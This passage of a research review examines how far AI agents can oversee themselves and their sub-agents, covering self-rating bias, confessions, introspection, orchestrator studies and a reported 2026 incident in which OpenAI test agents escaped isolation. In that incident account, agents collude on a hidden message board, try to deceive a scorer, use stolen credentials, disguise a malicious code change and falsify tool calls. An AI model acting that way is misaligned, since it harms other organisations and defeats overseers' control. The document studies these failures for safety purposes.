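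Defining acceptable behaviour in terms of its effects is no easier. Jilk takes the rule "never kill a human" and assumes the agent can identify humans reliably. Its designers still have to define killing. A list of weapons and poisons would always be incomplete, and an agent with a reason to kill would look for a method not on the list. If they instead forbid the agent from causing a death, they have to define causing, which raises difficult questions about responsibility and acceptable risk. A bridge designer, for example, takes a small risk with other people's lives in every project.

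A proof also needs a model of the world to connect actions with their effects. Jilk points out that physics is incomplete and that even well-understood systems can be chaotic, so small errors in measurement soon ruin a prediction. Models of human behaviour are much less reliable. He concludes that people should stop talking about certainty or proof that a general AI will have good effects. He accepts that formal methods may be useful in narrow domains and may give some confidence that one approach is safer than another.

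Guaranteed Safe AI, a research programme that David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse, Yoshua Bengio and others proposed in 2024, makes these requirements explicit. It requires a mathematical model of how an AI system affects the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification according to the model. The guarantees can be probabilistic, so the programme does not depend on the certainty that Jilk rejects. But his objections to the model and the specification still apply, because even a precise probability is only as reliable as the model used to calculate it.

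Suppose the verifier showed that the firm's agent had less than a one in 10,000 chance of buying unsafe steel. The model might assume that forged certificates turn up at random, as they did in past records. But a forger who learned which details the agent checked could make certificates that passed every time, so the real risk would be far higher. The model would also have to cover any program the agent might write, which brings back the halting problem unless the agent can write only programs the verifier can check.

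Such a guarantee is therefore most believable when people already have good models of what the agent deals with and the agent has few ways to create anything new. Engineers understand steel and gravity well enough to trust a proof about an agent that only calculates the load on a beam. A proof about an agent that negotiates with suppliers and launches sub-agents would need a model of what those suppliers and sub-agents might do, including people who had read the proof and were looking for what it left out.

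## How well present systems judge themselves and their sub-agents

When nobody can prove what an agent and its helpers will do, people have to rely on checks during the job. Language-model agents already carry out some of these checks by reviewing their own code, rating the risk of their own actions and reading what their sub-agents send back. Most of the measurements from 2025 and 2026 concern written work and launched helpers, so they apply more to the construction firm's steel-buying helper than to the planner hidden inside its agent.

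### How models rate their own actions

Tsui and colleagues (2025) found that language models corrected errors from an outside source but missed identical errors in their own output. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) looked for a similar weakness in agents that decide whether an action is safe or correct.

In one study, ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI rated actions in several formats. In the baseline format, a user presented the action in a new conversation. In the others, the model rated something it had apparently just done, either earlier in the same conversation or in the same response as the rating. The action was the same in each format, so any difference in the ratings had to come from the format.

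Khullar and colleagues had models write and rate fixes for problems in SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems with tests that show whether a fix works. They measured how well the ratings separated working fixes from broken ones using AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen working fix gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen broken one, with ties counting as half. AUROC was 0.99 when the model rated the fix in a new conversation, 0.92 when the fix came from an earlier turn, and 0.89 when the model wrote and rated the fix in one response. As AUROC fell, ratings rose more for broken fixes than for working ones.

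In a security test, the researchers hid comments in the code that told the model to do something unsafe. They kept the fixes in which the model had obeyed, then asked the model whether to approve them. In one setting, the bias made approval five times as likely. Another test simulated an office where an agent could leak confidential documents by email. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a leak 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a new conversation, but 0 when it had just leaked the documents itself. Ratings shifted in the opposite direction five to ten times less often.

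Just telling a model "you wrote this" typically changed its ratings by less than half a point out of 10. The bias appeared when the layout of the conversation implied that the model had acted, and it was strongest when the model really had acted. Giving a model more room to reason did not consistently reduce the bias.

A developer could easily miss this, because a model rating another model's fixes in the same self-review format still had an AUROC of 0.99. The construction firm might therefore test a reviewer on old steel orders and find it almost perfect, only for it to perform noticeably worse once the agent started reviewing its own orders.

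To apply the remedy, a developer only has to copy the action and its history into a new conversation. This supports Herd's proposal to have a fresh instance review each plan. However, a fresh instance is still the same model, and Khullar and colleagues cite earlier evidence that models favour text they find predictable, which includes their own, and that this preference extends to similar models. They acknowledge that their prompts were simple and that they did not study long jobs, in which an agent would have many earlier actions to judge.

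These models were very unlikely to be scheming, although an agent that excuses its own actions may look as if it is deliberately covering for itself. Even if a developer could prove that an agent had no hidden goal, that would not show that the agent could judge its own work.

### Asking a model what it did

Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, trained a version of GPT-5 to follow its answer with a confession, a separate report on whether the answer had complied with its instructions. The confession was rewarded only for honesty and did not affect the answer's reward, so training gave the model no incentive to lie about a bad answer. When its answer lied or left out a shortcoming, the model often admitted this in the confession, and the confessions became modestly more honest with training.

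Khullar and colleagues list confessions among the methods that have a model judge what it has just done, and their own models were too lenient when judging this way. Training for honesty might counteract that leniency, so their results do not show that confessions fail. But a model cannot confess a fault it does not recognize. If a sub-agent buying steel mistook a forged certificate for a real one, it would honestly report that it had followed its instructions.

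Confessions and self-ratings both depend on what a model can tell about itself. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers at Anthropic tested whether a model's reports about its "thoughts" are connected to what happens inside its network. In the main experiment, they told the model that they might add a pattern of activity representing a particular concept to its network. They then added one while the model was running and asked whether it noticed anything. Models sometimes detected the pattern and named the concept, as Claude Opus 4.1 did with "all caps".

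The researchers included control trials without an injection because a model that always claimed to notice something would otherwise appear to do well. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) uses a similar test and tells the model that half the trials are controls.

These experiments suggest that models have some access to their internal states but do not report them reliably. Claude described one injected concept as "overly intense", and the Anthropic researchers warn that such details may be embellishments that the prompt encouraged. If the firm asked its agent why it had chosen a supplier, the answer might be partly true and partly invented, and the engineer could not tell which parts were true just by reading it.

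The researchers also knew what they had injected, so they could check the model's answer. Nobody has comparable knowledge of a learned optimizer to check an answer against. A model that can notice an injected pattern for "all caps" may still be unable to notice that part of its own network has learned to postpone safety inspections. The experiments therefore suggest a possible tool for internal oversight, but give little reason to expect an agent to discover its own misaligned parts.

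### What an orchestrator catches

An orchestrator judges work it did not produce, so it should avoid some of this leniency. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared groups of agents with and without an orchestrator, matching their tools, prompts and computing budgets. It tested 260 combinations of nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, five ways of organizing the agents, and six sets of tasks, including financial analysis, web research and software repair.

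In the unchecked groups, agents worked separately and a final step joined their results without comparing them. In the orchestrated groups, a lead agent divided the task, checked the results and combined them over several rounds. Other groups debated as equals, and a hybrid design had a lead agent whose helpers also talked directly with each other.

| Arrangement | Tasks solved | Average turns | Contradictions | Omitted context | Coordination failures |
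|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 7.2 | 12.3–18.7% | 15.8–25.2% | None possible |
| Unchecked group | 37.0% | 11.4 | 16.8% | 24.1% | 0% |
| Debate among equals | 47.7% | 26.1 | 11.5% | 11.2% | 3.2% |
| Orchestrated group | 46.3% | 27.7 | 9.1% | 8.3% | 1.8% |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 44.3 | – | – | 12.4% |

Orchestrated groups contradicted themselves less often than unchecked groups, lost track of much less information, and solved more tasks. But they did no better overall than a single agent and took almost four times as many turns. Groups whose members debated as equals did about as well as orchestrated groups, so a group can catch errors without a supervisor.

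Kim and colleagues also report that unchecked groups amplified errors by a factor of 17.2 and orchestrated groups by a factor of 4.4. These figures estimate, from the text of each run, the extra work that coordination failures caused; they are not failure rates. Measured by failed tasks, the amplification was about 1.1 to 1.3. The unchecked groups failed 63 per cent of tasks on average and the single agents 53.4 per cent, a ratio of about 1.18. After the researchers controlled for other features of the groups, such as efficiency, their measure of error amplification had no significant effect of its own on success.

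*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) offers a simple model of what checking should achieve. Suppose each of n helpers makes an error with probability p, the orchestrator catches each error with probability d, and the job fails if any error survives. If the errors are independent, and so are the orchestrator's chances of catching them, then

probability of failure = 1 − (1 − p(1 − d))^n

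If each of ten helpers has a 2 per cent chance of error, an unchecked job fails about 18 per cent of the time. An orchestrator that catches three errors in four reduces this to about 5 per cent.

The same paper presents Kim and colleagues' figures of 17.2 and 4.4 alongside this model, but they can't be the model's ratio of group failure to single-agent failure. In the model, an unchecked group of n agents is at most n times as likely to fail as one agent, and the main experiments used no more than four agents per group.

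The assumption of independent errors is the more serious weakness. Ten copies of one model may all accept the same kind of forged certificate, and an orchestrator running on that model may accept it too.

Agents can also pass errors to each other. In *From Spark to Fire* (2026), researchers planted an error in the instructions of a group's first agent and measured how many of the others adopted it. When each agent passed its work to the next, the error spread step by step. When agents heard from several others, repeated mentions of the error made them more likely to adopt it. For example, if each mention had a 30 per cent chance of convincing an agent, three independent mentions would have about a 66 per cent chance (1 − 0.7³). An orchestrator that treated agreement among its helpers as confirmation would become more confident in the error as it spread.

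The benefit of an orchestrator also depended on the task. On financial analysis, orchestrated groups solved 63.1 per cent of tasks, compared with 34.9 per cent for a single agent, because different agents could study regulation, company filings and operations at the same time. On planning tasks in the game Minecraft, an orchestrator reduced success from 56.8 to 28.2 per cent. A single agent could make one kind of wall in three turns, whereas the orchestrated group assigned one agent to look up the recipe and another to check supplies that every agent could already see.

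The experiments do not isolate the value of checking, because the orchestrator also planned the work and combined the results. Some of its advantage on financial analysis probably came from dividing the work well.

Kim and colleagues also mixed stronger and weaker models on a web-research benchmark. In all three model families, orchestrated groups did better with strong helpers than with a strong orchestrator. This suggests a firm could save money on the orchestrator, but it is little evidence about safety, because a weak orchestrator can pass on good work from honest helpers without being able to detect bad work from a dishonest one. Demski and Garrabrant's warning about relying on an overseer to outsmart the parts it supervises still applies.

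Checking is a common point of failure. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri and colleagues (2025) identified 14 ways that groups of language-model agents go wrong and sorted them into faults in the specification of the task or system, misalignment between agents, and faults in verification. Their agreement score for this classification was 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. A faulty specification is especially hard for an orchestrator to catch because the orchestrator may judge the helper's work by the same faulty instructions.

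### What developers ask of orchestrators

AI developers have begun to set rules for models that direct other models. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, treats an orchestrator as the operator or user of its sub-agents, so the sub-agents should take instructions from it as they would from a person in that role. The orchestrator should treat whatever they send back as information and need not obey any instructions in it. The constitution also asks Claude not to collude with other AIs, including copies of itself, in unsafe behaviour, and to report such behaviour to the people it works for.

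OpenAI's Model Spec, the equivalent document for its models, also gives no authority by default to instructions in a tool's output. It says an agent working independently should stay within an agreed scope, which covers the subgoals it may pursue and the side effects it may cause. If the firm has ruled out uninspected mills, its agent should not get around the rule by asking a helper to order from one.

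*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), a framework by Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind, treats delegation as a transfer of authority and responsibility as well as work. It proposes that agents delegate a task only if someone can verify the result, and that they divide a task whose result would be too hard to verify into smaller ones until verification becomes possible.

This rule makes sense for a price list, because an orchestrator can compare the list with the mills' own quotes. It is harder to apply to the choice of an honest supplier. A supplier's honesty, like the quality of the cat picture in the informed oversight problem, has no short proof, and dividing the task does not produce one.

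Anthropic and OpenAI want the model itself to refuse bad instructions from other agents, which is a kind of internal oversight. Their documents describe intended behaviour and are not evidence that models behave this way.

### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI tested how well several of its models could attack software. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got past the controls meant to isolate them from the internet. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

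The main independent account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents, including the agents' written reasoning, and a copy of more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged.

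OpenAI's researchers launched tens of thousands of agents in parallel, in separate runs that were meant to be isolated, so none was a sub-agent of another. About 95 per cent of those in the attack were instances of an internal research model, and about 5 per cent were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available. Many had tasks they could not complete in the permitted way. While looking for a way to cheat, they found they could leave messages for each other in a shared system for installing software.

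About 1,200 agents joined this improvised message board, and roughly 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face. Most hoped to learn how an automated scorer would grade their work so that they could deceive it. They believed the scorer would read their transcripts and reject a cheat, but OpenAI had not set up such a check.

A hierarchy developed even though no agent had launched the others. One agent became a major coordinator and sent about a tenth of all assignments during its active periods. The agents that accepted these assignments often passed on parts of the work. Nine of the 30 agents that METR sampled at random had received an assignment from this coordinator, directly or through other agents.

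This shows a gap in rules that cover only the sub-agents an agent starts. Nayebi proposes copying safety measures into each new sub-agent, but that would not have governed these agents, which somebody else had launched before they found each other. The agents may also have treated messages from their peers as instructions. An OpenAI researcher told METR that the agents had learned in training to collaborate with other agents in some situations, but METR did not investigate whether this explained their behaviour.

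The agents developed their own checks. They could claim ownership of shared resources, ask others to hold off, and veto a plan. In one case, an agent announced a countdown and waited for objections before replacing a teammate's missing file. In another, an agent allowed only about 40 seconds for a veto on a riskier plan, then went ahead when nobody replied.

Most of these checks protected the group's project from its own members. In at least one exception, an agent considered emailing the owner of a private dataset for access, worried that this might be manipulative, and asked the group for consent. Ethical concerns stopped the plan.

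METR found strong evidence that agents often knew their actions were outside their assigned task. One decided the activity was malicious and refused to take part. Another would not risk shutting down Hugging Face's machines but kept using credentials it had no right to. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 per cent quickly joined in.

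Internal oversight has to recognize a bad action and then prevent it. Many of these agents recognized that the action was bad, but very few refrained from it. They usually gave more weight to cheating the scorer or helping their peers than to their own judgement. An agent that rated its own risks more accurately might have behaved much the same.

One breach can't show how often this would happen elsewhere. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the tests, and the impossible tasks gave agents an unusual reason to cheat. METR checked samples of only 10 to 30 transcripts for signs that agents understood they were breaking the rules, so the proportion that did is uncertain. The case also doesn't show that a separate internal overseer would have failed, because METR describes no overseer that could block an agent's actions.

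OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* claims that the guardrails in the company's products would have detected the incident as unsafe. METR also thought that OpenAI's cyber classifiers, filters the company had switched off for the tests, would likely have blocked many of the actions. Neither claim comes from a trial with the safeguards on, but both suggest that an overseer with power over the agents could have made a difference where the agents' own judgement did not.

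### Judges inside and outside the agent

OpenAI's staff had a chance to stop this earlier. Its agents had used unauthorized message boards in training since May. On 4 July, heavy traffic from agents caused an outage in the shared software system, and a security investigation began the next day. OpenAI paused some tests, dealt with a flaw that had given agents control of the system, and erased the existing messages. It approved a restart on 7 July. By the evening of 8 July, agents had created the message board they would use for the attack.

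The attack began on 11 July, and Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several warnings. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, describes how OpenAI learned that its agents were responsible. After an internal investigation, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials involved and found that it had already done so.

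Hundreds of agents changed plans within hours, and no team could have read their messages as they arrived. But the earlier outage gave people several days to act. They repaired the flaw they had found, then restarted tests in which agents still had impossible tasks and another way to communicate. Reading the messages faster would have helped only if someone had drawn the right conclusion from them.

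Lack of access is easier to fix. METR was an outside judge, but OpenAI gave METR's researchers the agents' raw reasoning, which an internal overseer might also have used. The researchers still could not read it all, because many transcripts contained millions of tokens. They also had to allow for tampering, since agents had falsified tool calls in about 7 per cent of the transcripts, apparently only in small tests.

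METR gave much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol agents, which often managed large nested trees of sub-agents. The investigation used roughly $400,000 of computing credits and produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, but the researchers could check only part of it. They concluded that the work could not have been done in the available time without AI, and that using AI had made it less trustworthy.

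One analysis agent overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The reviewers also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one transcript, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project, with a description that made it look harmless. The reviewer did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. A second reviewer said the first might have overstated the problem, because other agents had approved the change.

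The reviewers were instances of a model that had taken part in the breach, so this may be an example of a shared blind spot. They were reading other agents' transcripts and had no actions of their own to defend, so the leniency that Khullar and colleagues measured should not have affected them. However, METR did not compare them with reviewers based on an unrelated model, who might have been just as sympathetic. METR thought that a reasonable human with the same instructions and enough time would have avoided most of the reviewers' errors.

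The value of another reviewer depends on whether it makes different mistakes. Suppose two reviewers each miss 20 per cent of bad steel orders. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss only 4 per cent. If they always miss the same orders, the second reviewer adds nothing. A fresh copy of the firm's agent probably falls between these extremes, and its designers need to measure how much its mistakes overlap with the original's.

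An internal judge based on the same model is fast and can see the agent's work, but it may share the agent's mistakes. A staff engineer is more independent but slower, and usually sees less. The firm can combine some of these advantages by giving a different model the agent's full record and the power to pause an order. The engineer can then review difficult cases.

The engineer should also examine some orders that the automated reviewer approved, because he won't learn what it misses if he sees only the ones it flags. Suppose 20 of the firm's 1,000 approved orders contain a kind of forgery that the reviewer cannot detect. If the engineer examines each approved order with 5 per cent probability, he has about a 64 per cent chance of seeing at least one of the forgeries. If he recognizes it, that could be enough to show him what the reviewer misses, but the firm may already have built a bridge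 with the steel. Random checks are therefore much more useful for mistakes that the firm can reverse.

### What carries over to more capable agents

More capable models may not judge themselves more fairly. The bias that Khullar and colleagues found appeared in every model they tested, though not in every setting, and extra reasoning did not reliably remove it. Having a model judge its work in a new conversation avoids the bias for now. A more capable model might recognize its own work even there, since earlier research found that GPT-4 could recognize text it had written. But telling the models that they had written something barely affected their ratings, so recognition alone may not bias them much.

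The results on orchestrators may become less relevant to today's tasks as models improve. Kim and colleagues' most robust finding was that adding agents tended to reduce performance once a single agent could solve more than about 45 per cent of a set of tasks. If this holds, developers will have less reason to use an orchestrator for work that one agent can do well, and will lose whatever checking the orchestrator provided. More capable agents will also take on longer jobs, where delegation may still help. A developer who wants oversight for safety therefore can't assume that the most efficient design will include it.

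The helpers in these controlled comparisons were also trying to do the task, so the errors that orchestrators caught were honest contradictions and omissions. A capable helper with another goal would take care to avoid these. An orchestrator that catches three in four honest errors might not catch the same share of deliberate deceptions. The measurements also provide almost no evidence about simulated agents or learned optimizers, apart from the limited findings on introspection.

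The failure of restraint in the Hugging Face breach may carry over more readily to more capable agents, because it did not result from a lack of understanding. Such agents would probably recognize a forbidden action at least as well, and could still decide to take it. For its agent's judgement to protect anyone, the firm needs a mechanism that enforces that judgement, such as software that the agent cannot change and that holds every steel order until a reviewer approves it.
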